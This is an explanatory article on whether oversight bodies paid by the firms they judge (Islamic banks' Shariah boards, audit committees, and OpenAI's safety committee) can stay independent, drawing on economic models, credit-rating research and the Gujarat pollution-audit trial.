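# Independence of ethics and safety boards paid by the firms they oversee

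## Shariah boards, audit committees and AI lab oversight bodies

An oversight body is a board, committee or trust that judges whether a firm meets an ethical, religious, financial or safety standard. In many industries, the firm chooses and pays the body's members. Islamic banks do this with their Shariah boards, panels of scholars who rule on whether a bank's products comply with Islamic law. Publicly traded companies have audit committees, which oversee their accounts. More recently, several AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have set up committees or trusts to oversee safety.

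Shariah boards, audit committees and AI lab oversight bodies all face the same difficulty. Outsiders cannot check the firm's conduct and have little reason to take management's word for it, so the firm needs a reviewer's approval to be trusted, but it also chooses and pays that reviewer. Approval is informative only if the reviewer could have refused it, and a firm that controls the reviewer's seat and income can make refusal unlikely.

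### What a Shariah board does

Islamic law forbids lending at interest, so Islamic banks rebuild familiar financial products out of sales, leases and partnerships. A common one is the murabaha, a sale at a disclosed mark-up. Suppose a customer wants a $20,000 car and cannot pay at once. A conventional bank would lend the money at interest, while an Islamic bank buys the car and resells it to the customer for, say, $23,000, payable over three years. The monthly payments may be identical, but scholars who accept the product distinguish it from a loan because the Islamic bank owned the car for a time and carried the risk of owning it.

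Bank staff bring a design like this to the Shariah board before launch. The scholars read the contracts and ask whether the bank takes ownership of the car before selling it, who bears the loss if the car is damaged in between, and where a late-payment charge goes, since it could amount to interest under another name. They may ask for changes before they issue a fatwa, a scholar's opinion on a point of Islamic law, which here approves or refuses the product.

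*Corporate Governance and Shariah Compliance in Institutions Offering Islamic Financial Services*, a World Bank working paper by Grais and Pellegrini (2006), lists the Shariah board's duties after a product launches: verifying that transactions follow the fatwas, disposing of income the bank should not have earned, and certifying compliance in a report that often forms part of the bank's annual report. At all 13 institutions they examined, the Shariah board approved products in advance, but in at least two, Al Rajhi in Saudi Arabia and Dubai Islamic Bank, a separate review unit was solely responsible for the later check. Scholars on such boards depend on others to learn whether the bank followed the contracts they approved.

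According to *Corporate Governance in Institutions Offering Islamic Financial Services* (Grais and Pellegrini, 2006), five Islamic institutions had placed large sums with the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) before it collapsed in 1991. One of them reportedly had a quarter of its assets there. The institutions understood that BCCI would invest the money in commodity contracts that Islamic law permits, but its auditor later reported finding no evidence that it had entered into any. Approving the arrangement on paper could not have protected the institutions' customers, because the permitted trades apparently never took place.

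### Why Islamic banks need the approval

An Islamic bank needs its Shariah scholars' approval to do business. Grais and Pellegrini quote the governor of Bahrain's monetary authority, who said that Islamic banks had grown mainly by serving a "captive market" of people who would deal only with a strictly Islamic institution. A bank that loses its scholars' approval risks losing those customers. Al Amer's 2018 University of Leeds law thesis, *Sharia Supervisory Board in Islamic Banks*, put the industry's assets at more than $2 trillion in 2017.

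Even customers who care strongly about whether a bank follows Islamic law may struggle to police the bank themselves. The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse: they leave, or they stay and complain. Both depend on noticing the problem. Grais and Pellegrini point out that customers are likely to lack knowledge of Islamic law, finance, or both, that the products are complex, and that banks disclose little. Scholars also disagree about what the law permits.

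This is why a bank can profit from a product its scholars should have refused. In the car example, a bank that lends the money without buying the car avoids the paperwork and the risk of ownership, but it can still charge the $3,000 mark-up and display the same certificate. The customer, who wanted to avoid interest, has in effect paid it without knowing. If the scholars refuse the product, the bank loses what it would have earned, and they can also make the bank give improper income to charity. Managers therefore have a financial reason to pressure the scholars.

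Grais and Pellegrini think two things limit this pressure. Shariah scholars are usually respected figures whose careers would suffer badly if a dishonest ruling were exposed, and managers who interfered could lose their jobs. The General Council for Islamic Banks and Financial Institutions, an industry body, sampled about 6,000 fatwas by more than a hundred scholars and found 90% of them consistent across banks. Grais and Pellegrini read this as a sign of substantial independence.

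Neither point is strong evidence of independence. Reputation deters misconduct that people are likely to discover, but banks have Shariah boards because customers discover so little themselves. Reputation probably also deters outright false rulings more than generous readings of disputed points. The 90% agreement could result from boards being equally lenient or sharing scholars. Still, it makes it less likely that banks routinely obtained rulings that no other board would have given.

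### What an audit committee does

An audit committee is the part of a company's board of directors that oversees how managers prepare the financial statements and how an outside accounting firm (the auditor) examines them. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made the audit committee of a listed company directly responsible for hiring the auditor, setting its fee and resolving its disagreements with management. Congress passed the Act after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

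An audit committee may have to consider a dispute over when to record revenue. Suppose a company ships goods in December to a distributor that may return them until March. Managers want to count the whole sale in this year's revenue, but the auditor thinks part of it belongs in next year's. The auditor takes the disagreement to the committee, which hears both sides and can talk to the auditor without managers present. If the managers do not give way, the auditor can decline to give the accounts a clean opinion, and the committee can decline to recommend the accounts to the full board.

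The company pays the auditor, and it also pays directors' fees to the members of the committee that is supposed to keep the auditor honest. The Act allows those fees but bars committee members from taking any other fee from the company, such as one for consulting, on the theory that management could use side payments as favours. Researchers have long studied whether committees designed this way produce better accounts.

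Al Amer argues that a Shariah board has more in common with an outside auditor than with anything inside a company, and that its current place in the bank's structure significantly compromises the independence it needs. Whereas auditors apply accounting standards that a separate organisation writes, a Shariah board commonly decides what Islamic law requires of a product and then certifies that the bank complied, so a lenient reading at the start carries through to the annual report. Al Amer proposes that a national board set the standards and independent Shariah firms do the audits.

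### What an AI lab's safety committee does

AI labs have not settled on one form of oversight body. The Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is an ordinary example.

Most of the work on a new model happens before the committee hears of it. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, staff test the model for dangerous abilities and compare the results with the company's risk tiers. In the highest tier for cyberattacks, for instance, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The company then judges whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable and records its reasoning, including the conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that inform this record. Outside experts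 may also contribute, but OpenAI does not commit to consulting them.

OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its leadership would brief its safety committee on safety tests before each major release. The committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with any concerns. It would also receive reports on how models behaved once they were in use. The committee had just reviewed the launch criteria and test results for o1, a model released that month.

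Members of AI lab oversight bodies typically review a file assembled by company staff, using thresholds from the company's own safety framework. New laws in California and the European Union require labs to have such a framework but let them decide much of its content. At OpenAI, the safety committee does oversee material changes to the framework.

The committee's role now has some legal backing. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators in California and Delaware had made oversight by its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, a key part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to adopt a new corporate structure. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI nonprofit, which oversees the company, and the agreements let the committee require the company to halt a release.

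### Independence, capture and opinion shopping

Independence in form means meeting written tests, such as not being an employee of the firm or not taking consulting fees from it. When OpenAI (2024) announced its safety committee in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations, and one of its four members was Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman failed the simplest of these tests because he was an employee helping to judge his own company's releases. By September he was no longer a member, and the committee's four members all came from outside the company's management.

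Independence in fact, meaning the willingness and ability to reach a verdict the firm dislikes, is much harder to observe. The best public evidence about OpenAI's committee is court testimony by Kolter, quoted in a critical review of OpenAI's governance by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that the company had not pushed back. This is evidence of willingness, but the public does not know when the delays happened, how long they lasted or how much they hurt the company. A delay of a few days that suits everyone is a weak test of independence.

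An oversight body is captured when it regularly serves the interests of the firm it judges. A Shariah board would be captured if, year after year, it approved whatever management proposed, including products it would have refused on the merits. A high approval rate alone does not prove capture, because staff who know the scholars' views may drop proposals they expect the board to reject. "Capture" can also mean the takeover of a firm by its owners, and Grais and Pellegrini use it in that sense for Ihlas Finance House, a Turkish institution that collapsed in 2001 after almost $1 billion of its deposits had gone to shareholders in connected loans.

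Opinion shopping means choosing or replacing reviewers to get a favourable opinion. The company in the December example would be opinion shopping if it quietly asked other accounting firms how they would treat the sale, then hired the one with the convenient answer. When the reviewers are Shariah scholars, this is usually called fatwa shopping. Grais and Pellegrini also use that term for managers pressuring the scholars they already have.

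Cross-board membership means one person sits on the oversight bodies of several firms at once. A scholar who advises three banks has less to lose by offending any one of them, but also knows the unreleased products of three competitors. Malaysia has discouraged scholars from sitting on more than one board because of this access to confidential information, though Grais and Pellegrini warn that a scholar with a single client may grow too close to it.

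### Six questions about any oversight body

Independence in fact is hard to observe directly, so it helps to look at the arrangements that make it more or less likely. The same six questions apply to a Shariah board, an audit committee and an AI lab's safety committee.

1. Who appoints the members? The shareholders of an Islamic bank generally appoint its Shariah board, acting through the board of directors. An audit committee consists of directors whom the full board has chosen. At OpenAI the nonprofit's board is meant to watch over the company, but Not For Private Gain found in early September 2026 that every member except Kolter also sat on the company's own board.

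2. Who pays them, and who sets the amount? In Islamic banks, management proposes the scholars' pay and the board of directors approves it, so the people under review have a hand in the fee. Companies pay their audit committee members too, and few people conclude from this alone that every audit committee is worthless. Payment by the firm therefore cannot settle the matter. Its size, its form and the person who controls it may all make a difference, as may the answers to the other five questions.

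3. Who can remove them? Two reviewers on the same pay are in different positions if one has a fixed term and the other can lose the seat a month after an unwelcome ruling.

4. Who supplies the information? The Islamic institutions that dealt with BCCI had an understanding about where their money was going, and apparently no effective check on it. OpenAI's leadership briefs its safety committee, whose members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have dedicated staff of their own.

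5. What can the body stop? A Shariah board can refuse a product. An audit committee can dismiss the auditor. OpenAI's committee has an approval right over the company's actions on "safety and security", but the company has not published the contract terms that would show how far those words reach. They might cover only the release of a model, or also its training and its use inside the company.

6. What does it publish? Grais and Pellegrini would have banks disclose every fatwa, along with the board's duties and the way it makes decisions, so that outsiders could judge its work. US audit committees publish a short annual statement that they have reviewed the accounts and discussed them with management and the auditor, which reveals little about any argument along the way. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's committee in September 2026, took up the point in *Personal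 statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). Christiano did not ask readers to treat the appointment as an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and wrote that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

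## Theory: why a paid reviewer may approve too much

Economists have modeled when auditors and credit rating agencies gain by approving something they should refuse. In these models, the answer depends on the fee, what happens to the reviewer after a refusal, and whether anyone would find out about a wrong approval.

### What the reviewer stands to lose

Take the bank from the car example, and suppose it wants to sell cars on instalments without ever owning them. A scholar on its Shariah board can see that the product is a loan under another name. Refusing it could cost the scholar the seat. Approving it could cost the scholar's good name, if the truth came out. A scholar who cared only about money would approve the product when

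d(F + sO) > pL

where

- F is the scholar's fee from this bank,
- O is the scholar's fees from other firms,
- d is the amount by which a refusal raises the chance of dismissal,
- s is the share of those other fees that the scholar would also lose by becoming known as strict,
- p is the chance that someone exposes the wrong approval,
- L is what the scholar loses in that case.

The left side is the expected cost of refusing, and the right side is the expected cost of approving wrongly. Few scholars care only about money, and guilt is unpleasant even if no one finds out what they did. So the inequality measures the financial pressure on a reviewer but can't be used to predict what a particular reviewer will do.

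Payment by the firm does not by itself show whether a reviewer is independent, because the incentive to approve also depends on the chances of dismissal and exposure. If the bank cannot dismiss the scholar, d is zero, and even a very large fee gives the scholar no financial reason to approve. A modest fee can be reason enough when dismissal is likely and exposure is unlikely.

### One seat or ten

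The same inequality shows what happens when a scholar sits on many boards. In this invented example, each seat pays $50,000 a year, and only one year's fees count. A refusal raises the chance of dismissal by 30 percentage points. The chance of exposure is 5%, and an exposed scholar loses every seat plus $200,000 of income from teaching and other work.

For a reviewer with one seat, refusing costs 0.3 × $50,000, or $15,000 on average, while approving wrongly costs 0.05 × $250,000, or $12,500 on average. The reviewer therefore expects to lose slightly less, by $2,500, from a wrong approval than from a refusal.

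A scholar with seats at ten banks has far more to lose from exposure, but may also have more to lose from a reputation for strictness. Which risk is greater depends on how the other nine banks behave.

| Scholar's position | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of approving wrongly | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seat | $15,000 | $12,500 | Approving |
| Ten seats; other banks do not mind strictness (s = 0) | $15,000 | $35,000 | Refusing |
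| Ten seats; strictness costs half the other fees (s = 0.5) | $82,500 | $35,000 | Approving |
| Ten seats; other banks mind neither strictness nor exposure | $15,000 | $12,500 | Approving |

In the last row, the other banks keep the scholar even after a scandal, so L falls back to $250,000 and the extra seats offer no protection.

If the scholar would lose every seat on exposure, each extra seat adds $50,000 × d × s to the cost of refusing and $50,000 × p to the cost of approving wrongly. Extra seats therefore push towards refusal only if s is less than p/d, which is one sixth in this example. If the chance of exposure were 1% instead of 5%, the threshold would drop to one thirtieth. Where wrong approvals rarely come to light, extra seats can therefore push the scholar towards approval even if other banks only slightly dislike strict scholars. This is a practical question for Islamic finance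 because some Shariah scholars hold dozens of seats.

### Auditors with many clients

The classic argument that having many clients makes a reviewer more independent comes from accounting. In *Auditor size and audit quality*, DeAngelo (1981) argued that large audit firms should be harder to pressure than small ones. In *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, Simunic and Stein (1986) set out the steps of this argument, which DeAngelo had spread over two papers.

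An auditor has to learn a new client's business, so the first audit costs more than later ones. Auditors competing for the client bid less than the first audit will cost them, then make the money back by charging more than later audits cost. Economists call this later surplus a quasi-rent. The client gains leverage from this arrangement, because an auditor who is replaced early never recovers the loss on the first audit. But an auditor with many clients earns a surplus from each of them and could lose all of it if caught cheating for one. If 100 clients each yielded a surplus of $10,000 (again an invented figure), an auditor who cheated to keep one client would be risking $990,000 to protect $10,000. The surplus from the other clients works like a bond that the auditor forfeits if caught.

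In the inequality, DeAngelo's auditor has a low s and an L that grows with every client. Simunic and Stein found the argument mechanical. They objected that nobody had shown the learning costs to be significant, and that DeAngelo had said little about why clients would want a strict auditor. They argue that investors cannot tell honest managers from dishonest ones, so some managers will pay for an auditor whose name investors trust. For such clients s is negative, because a reputation for strictness brings in business.

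A further difficulty is that a local office of an audit firm may depend heavily on a client that matters little to the firm as a whole. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, pointed out that local offices win the clients, run the audits and issue the reports. In their US data for 1996, no client accounted for as much as 0.2% of the total sales of the companies that any of the biggest audit firms audited nationwide. Within a local office, the average client accounted for about 8% of the sales audited.

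Reynolds and Francis tested whether audit offices were lenient with companies that were large relative to their other clients. They studied 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, 224 of which received a "going concern" warning, the auditor's statement that the company may not survive the coming year. After allowing for financial health, the relatively large clients were more likely to receive the warning. In a wider sample, large clients also had less room to adjust their reported profits through accounting estimates. Reynolds and Francis concluded that auditors were protecting themselves from lawsuits and lost reputation, which are worse when the client is large.

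This is good evidence against the simple claim that auditors are more lenient with clients who pay them more. But the comparison uses how auditors treat small clients as the objective standard, so it would miss leniency that they extended to everybody. It also looks at whole offices, while the person whose career depends on keeping an account is often one partner. And the auditors in the sample had an unusually large L. As Reynolds and Francis note, a claim over a 10% fall in the value of a company like General Motors would have exceeded any audit firm's worldwide annual revenue, but it is hard to think of a comparable claim against a Shariah scholar.

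### Asking until someone approves

If one reviewer refuses to approve a project, the firm can ask another instead of pressuring the first. This practice, called opinion shopping, can work even when every reviewer is honest, because honest reviewers sometimes approve projects by mistake.

Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of good products and 20% of bad ones, and half of all products are good. If 100 good products and 100 bad ones are each submitted once, the reviewer approves 90 of the good products and 20 of the bad ones. A customer who sees an approval can therefore be about 82% confident that the product is good.

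Now suppose each bank asks up to five reviewers, stops at the first approval and keeps the refusals secret. If the reviewers err independently, all five refuse a bad product with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The other 67% of bad products get through, along with practically all the good ones, so an approved product now has only a 60% chance of being good.

| Reviewers the firm may ask | Chance that a bad product gets an approval | Chance that an approved product is good |
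|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 82% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 3 | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |

Half the products were good to begin with, and with ten reviewers the share is barely higher among approved products, so a customer learns almost nothing from an approval. An honest bank that was approved by the first reviewer it asked cannot prove that it asked only one, so a wary customer will discount its approval too.

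Publishing refusals changes this a great deal, because the bank can still seek more opinions but customers can count them. Of the 100 good products, the first reviewer refuses 10, and a second reviewer then approves 9 of those. Of the 100 bad products, the first refuses 80, and the second approves 16 of those. A product with one public refusal and one approval therefore has a 36% chance of being good, compared with 50% for a product nobody has reviewed. A further approval would raise the chance to 72%.

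In credit ratings, investors have generally been unable to tell whether an issuer has approached an agency. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* models such a market and cites the observation that agencies seldom publish a detailed report on a deal they did not end up rating.

The result also changes if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all five share one reading of the law, so they all refuse the same products. Asking five is then no better than asking one, and the chance that an approved product complies with the law returns to 82%. If reviewers think alike on half the products and independently on the rest, the chance is about 69%. A bank therefore gains little by shopping among scholars who agree, but five approvals from such scholars also provide little more evidence of compliance than one.

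Publishing refusals would not stop every kind of shopping for approval. If banks already know which scholars are lenient, they can go to one of them first, and no one will refuse them. Outsiders would need to see each scholar's whole record of decisions to notice this.

### Two models of credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower or a financial product is to default, and the issuer usually pays for the rating. After many products with the top rating collapsed in 2007 and 2008, economists built models of what had gone wrong.

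In Skreta and Veldkamp's 2009 model, rating agencies are honest. Each produces an unbiased estimate, but the issuer can collect several and show investors the best. In an invented example, an asset is worth $100, and two agencies each independently estimate it $10 too high or $10 too low with equal chance. Each agency is right on average, but the higher of the two estimates is $110 three times out of four, so the figure investors see averages $105. If the errors were only $1, it would average $100.50.

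The bias comes from picking the highest estimate, and it grows with the size of the errors. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain the timing of the crisis. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s without obvious inflation, so payment alone could not explain why inflation appeared when it did. They argue that as products became more complex and harder to value, honest estimates spread further apart and shopping for ratings became worthwhile. The bias also depends on investors failing to allow for the selection. By the same reasoning, a bank would gain more by shopping for a ruling on a novel contract than on an ordinary murabaha.

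*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro 2010, published in the Journal of Finance in 2012) models a credit rating agency that may lie. The agency sets a fee and privately receives an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad. It then shows the issuer a report, and the issuer pays only if it publishes the report. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives, while trusting investors take the rating at face value. If the investment defaults and the agency turns out to have lied, investors ignore its ratings from then on.

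An issuer never buys a bad rating, so an agency that gives one loses the whole fee. The agency therefore inflates the rating whenever the fee exceeds its expected loss of reputation. This is the approval inequality with d = 1 and s = 0, which gives F > pL.

Several results follow from this. When more investors are trusting, issuers will pay more for a good rating and agencies are more tempted to supply one. Large and repeat issuers get more generous treatment. When an agency inflates a rating, sophisticated investors learn nothing and trusting ones buy too much, which leaves the market worse off than it would be with no agency.

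Competition between agencies may not help either. An issuer with reports from two honest agencies can publish only the favourable one. Bolton and colleagues find that two honest agencies therefore serve the market less well than one honest agency. Two honest agencies are still better than one that lies, so competition is harmful only if it does not make agencies more honest.

The paper also examines reforms. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that made issuers of some products pay up front, whatever the rating. In the model, this removes an agency's reason to lie, but the issuer can still hide a bad rating, so every rating must also be public. Together the two rules give the best outcome the agencies' information allows. But an agency that is paid whatever rating it gives has less reason to work carefully, so someone has to check its methods.

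A Shariah scholar on an annual retainer is already in a similar position, because the bank pays the same amount whether or not the scholar approves a product. The pressure comes when the scholar's seat is up for renewal, and the model leaves out renewal. Bolton and colleagues also assume that after a default investors can tell perfectly whether the agency lied, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". It is even less realistic for a religious ruling, because a product that breaks Islamic law can keep paying out for years without a default that would prompt an inquiry.

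### Bias that the reviewer does not notice

The reviewers discussed so far either judge honestly or know that they are giving the wrong answer. The Harvard researcher Max Bazerman and several co-authors think deliberate wrongdoing is the exception. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, traces the lack of independence to companies hiring, paying and sometimes firing their own auditors. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that most auditors under this arrangement slant their conclusions without realising it, a process it calls "moral seduction".

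A paid reviewer may approve too much partly because people with a stake in a conclusion notice the facts that support it and look harder for flaws in the facts that do not. Moore and colleagues cite research finding the same tendency in professionals. They also cite experiments in which people were more willing to go along with another person's biased proposal than to make one themselves. An auditor also responds to someone else's proposal, since management prepares the accounts and the auditor accepts or rejects them. So does a Shariah board that receives a finished contract.

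Small concessions may then lead to larger ones. Moore and colleagues describe a hypothetical auditor who lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. In the second year the client goes slightly over the line, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. In the third year the auditor accepts a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year the auditor and client are working together to hide the earlier violations. An honest misjudgement has become deliberate fraud, so one kind of bias can lead to the other.

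In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people believe their own slanted judgements. Participants affiliated with an interested party favoured that party both in public and in private judgements where they had a clear incentive to be objective. If they had been slanting their public judgements on purpose, their private ones should have been more accurate.

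This distinction affects which remedies work. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence* notes that people who see the problem as corruption tend to propose moral appeals or threats of punishment. A larger penalty raises L, but a reviewer who sincerely believes the approval is right sees no risk of exposure to weigh against the fee. Reducing the firm's power over the reviewer's seat should help with both kinds of bias. Moore and colleagues also suggest changing audit firms regularly and making auditors answer to respected experts whose opinions they cannot guess.

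Unconscious bias is also harder to prove. Investigators hope to find messages like the one Bolton and colleagues quote, in which a rating analyst wrote in 2007 that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". When the US Securities and Exchange Commission held hearings on auditors in 2000, the industry replied that nobody had found an audit tainted by consulting work. Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the accountants' institute, testified, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". Shamis may well have meant it, but on Moore and colleagues' account, a biased auditor would sincerely say the same.

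A theory that treats both confessions and denials as support is risky. Moore and colleagues concede that they have only indirect evidence that the power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse. Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. A trial in Gujarat, India, later provided more direct evidence by changing who paid the auditors.

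### When reputation is enough

The main argument for leaving reviewers to discipline themselves is that they sell credibility, and have nothing to sell once they lose it. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, treats the spread of an auditor's income over many clients as the key private incentive for good work, much as DeAngelo did. Antle, Griffin and colleagues (1997) analysed independence in terms of the interests of individual auditors and their firms in *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence*, a report for the American accountants' institute. The institute held that existing incentives were sufficient.

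That position is plausible where mistakes become known. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) shows that when well-informed investors trade on credit risk, the price makes a rating error easier to see, and agencies take more care. But when an Islamic bank skips the purchase of a car, no market price moves to reveal the omission.

For reputation to keep a reviewer honest, it also has to be worth more than the money on offer today. Bolton and colleagues extend their model to two periods and find that a rating agency inflates early on if future profits matter less to it than present ones, as they might near the end of a boom. They describe related work by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which an agency rates accurately until it has built up trust, then exploits that trust by inflating its ratings. A reviewer close to retirement could face the same temptation.

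Even a reviewer with a long future ahead may give it too little weight. Moore and colleagues note that refusing a client brings an immediate loss of income and goodwill, while the penalty for approving is distant and may never arrive. People often prefer a gamble to a sure loss. The reviewer's employer may have stronger reasons for caution than the reviewer but fail to act on them. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had an internal group whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards, but senior management overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

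Company audits are still worth having despite these problems. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) judge the accuracy of US audit opinions to be extraordinarily high. They estimate that the market value lost around disclosures of serious accounting corrections averages about 0.025% of total market value a year. US inspectors had found deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined, but a deficiency usually means the auditor gathered too little evidence, and the opinion may still be right.

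Corrections reveal only the errors that somebody found, so the true loss could be larger. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that being paid by the client routinely corrupts the auditor's verdict. US auditors do work under helpful conditions, because inspectors, lawsuits and share prices make errors more likely to surface or more expensive. Since 2002 they have also answered to audit committees instead of management, and Doxey and colleagues report that committee members value accurate opinions highly. Auditors have much less to fear from giving an accurate opinion when the client wants one.

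## Experiments on who pays the reviewer and on disclosing conflicts

A firm's own reviewer may be lenient because the firm pays them, or because the firm picked someone who was already lenient. Experiments can separate the two explanations by randomly assigning whom each reviewer works for.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and sends a report to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator can fine or close a plant whose report shows a violation.

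The court that created this system tried to limit the conflict of interest. As Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) explain in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and each of its teams could audit no more than 15 plants a year. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

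Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about $480 per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about $800. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator thought the reports were so poor that it barely reviewed them, so auditors who made up figures were unlikely to be caught, however severe the official penalty.

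The researchers took all 473 plants subject to the audit rule in two industrial regions and picked about half of them at random for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
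- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these backchecks but not where they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter earned $800 and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

In the approval inequality, random assignment brings d close to zero, because the plant cannot dismiss the auditor. Backchecks raise p. With a 20% chance of a backcheck at each plant, an auditor who invented figures at ten plants would have had an 89% chance of a backcheck at one or more of them. The higher fee raises L, because an auditor shut out of the scheme would lose more.

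To see how honest the ordinary audits were, the researchers sent the same colleges on unannounced visits to control-group plants, which still chose and paid their own auditors. The table shows the share of pollution readings within the legal limit.

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Within the limit, according to the colleges | Within the limit, according to the auditors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
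| The plant | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| The researchers | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

About 29% of the readings in ordinary audits falsely showed compliance. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely.

The false readings also bunched just under the limit. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors put 73% of control plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would have bunched there too. The new system reduced the bunching, but auditors still put 39% of plants in that range, while the colleges found 14% there.

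Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself, which guards against the possibility that honest firms were keener to join the new system. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. A smaller comparison that also adjusted for the colleges' readings found a difference in the same direction, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance.

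An auditor who reports accurately at one plant and falsely at another probably knows which report is false. The trial is therefore strong evidence about deliberate misreporting but weaker evidence about unconscious misreporting.

### What the plants did next

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the control plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

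This is probably because accurate audits were a risk mainly for plants that could expect a severe penalty from the regulator. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few control plants with very high readings raise the average a lot, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The new system also didn't get more plants to submit their audits. In the first year, 30% of the plants in the new system and 26% of the others filed none, and the dirtiest plants may have had the most reason not to file.

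### Which part of the package worked

The trial cannot separate the effects of the new system's parts, because every plant in that system got all of them. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and some parts would probably have done little alone. For example, if a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses who it is, the plant can shop for someone lenient. Backchecks alone would leave the same problem, because auditors would still win business by being known as lenient. Random assignment at the old price would not have covered the cost of the measurements.

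The extra money alone is unlikely to explain the result. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements cost an auditor about $520 more than skipping them, while the new fee was about $420 above the old average. A typical auditor who didn't fear backchecks would therefore have earned more by skipping the measurements and keeping the extra fee. They cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

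There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus worked. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control plants. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so another change at the start of the second year could explain the rise. There is weaker evidence that audit firms that had recently faced a backcheck became more accurate at control plants, perhaps because they now thought they could be checked there too.

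The Gujarat result therefore does not show that a central pool alone would work for AI labs or Islamic banks. The closest evidence on payment alone comes from a separate study by Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Strobl and Xia did not assign the agencies at random, but the pattern fits the theory that fees influence ratings.

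3ie, a non-profit that supported the trial, reports that Gujarat's regulator changed its rules on 23 January 2015 to require random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work. In a permanent system, backcheckers and auditors who meet year after year could start to collude, which a two-year trial may not reveal. Duflo and colleagues warn that the gains might then shrink.

### Auditors and agents who take a side

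Auditors in Gujarat who reported readings they never took could hardly have believed them. Laboratory experiments can test reviewers who do the work and sincerely report what they find.

Moore and colleagues gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the four largest US firms. In one case, a company pays $200 million for a loss-making football team whose debts exceed its assets by $12 million. The company records the $212 million difference between the price and the team's net assets as an asset called goodwill. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor.

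Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The gap is modest, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 4% of the time. Still, the auditors had reason to be on guard, since they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen after its conviction over Enron and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

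The experiment also varied whether auditors judged the company's figure before or after working out their own. The order made no detectable difference to how often they approved the figure, so the experiment gave no evidence that reviewing a finished proposal makes people more lenient.

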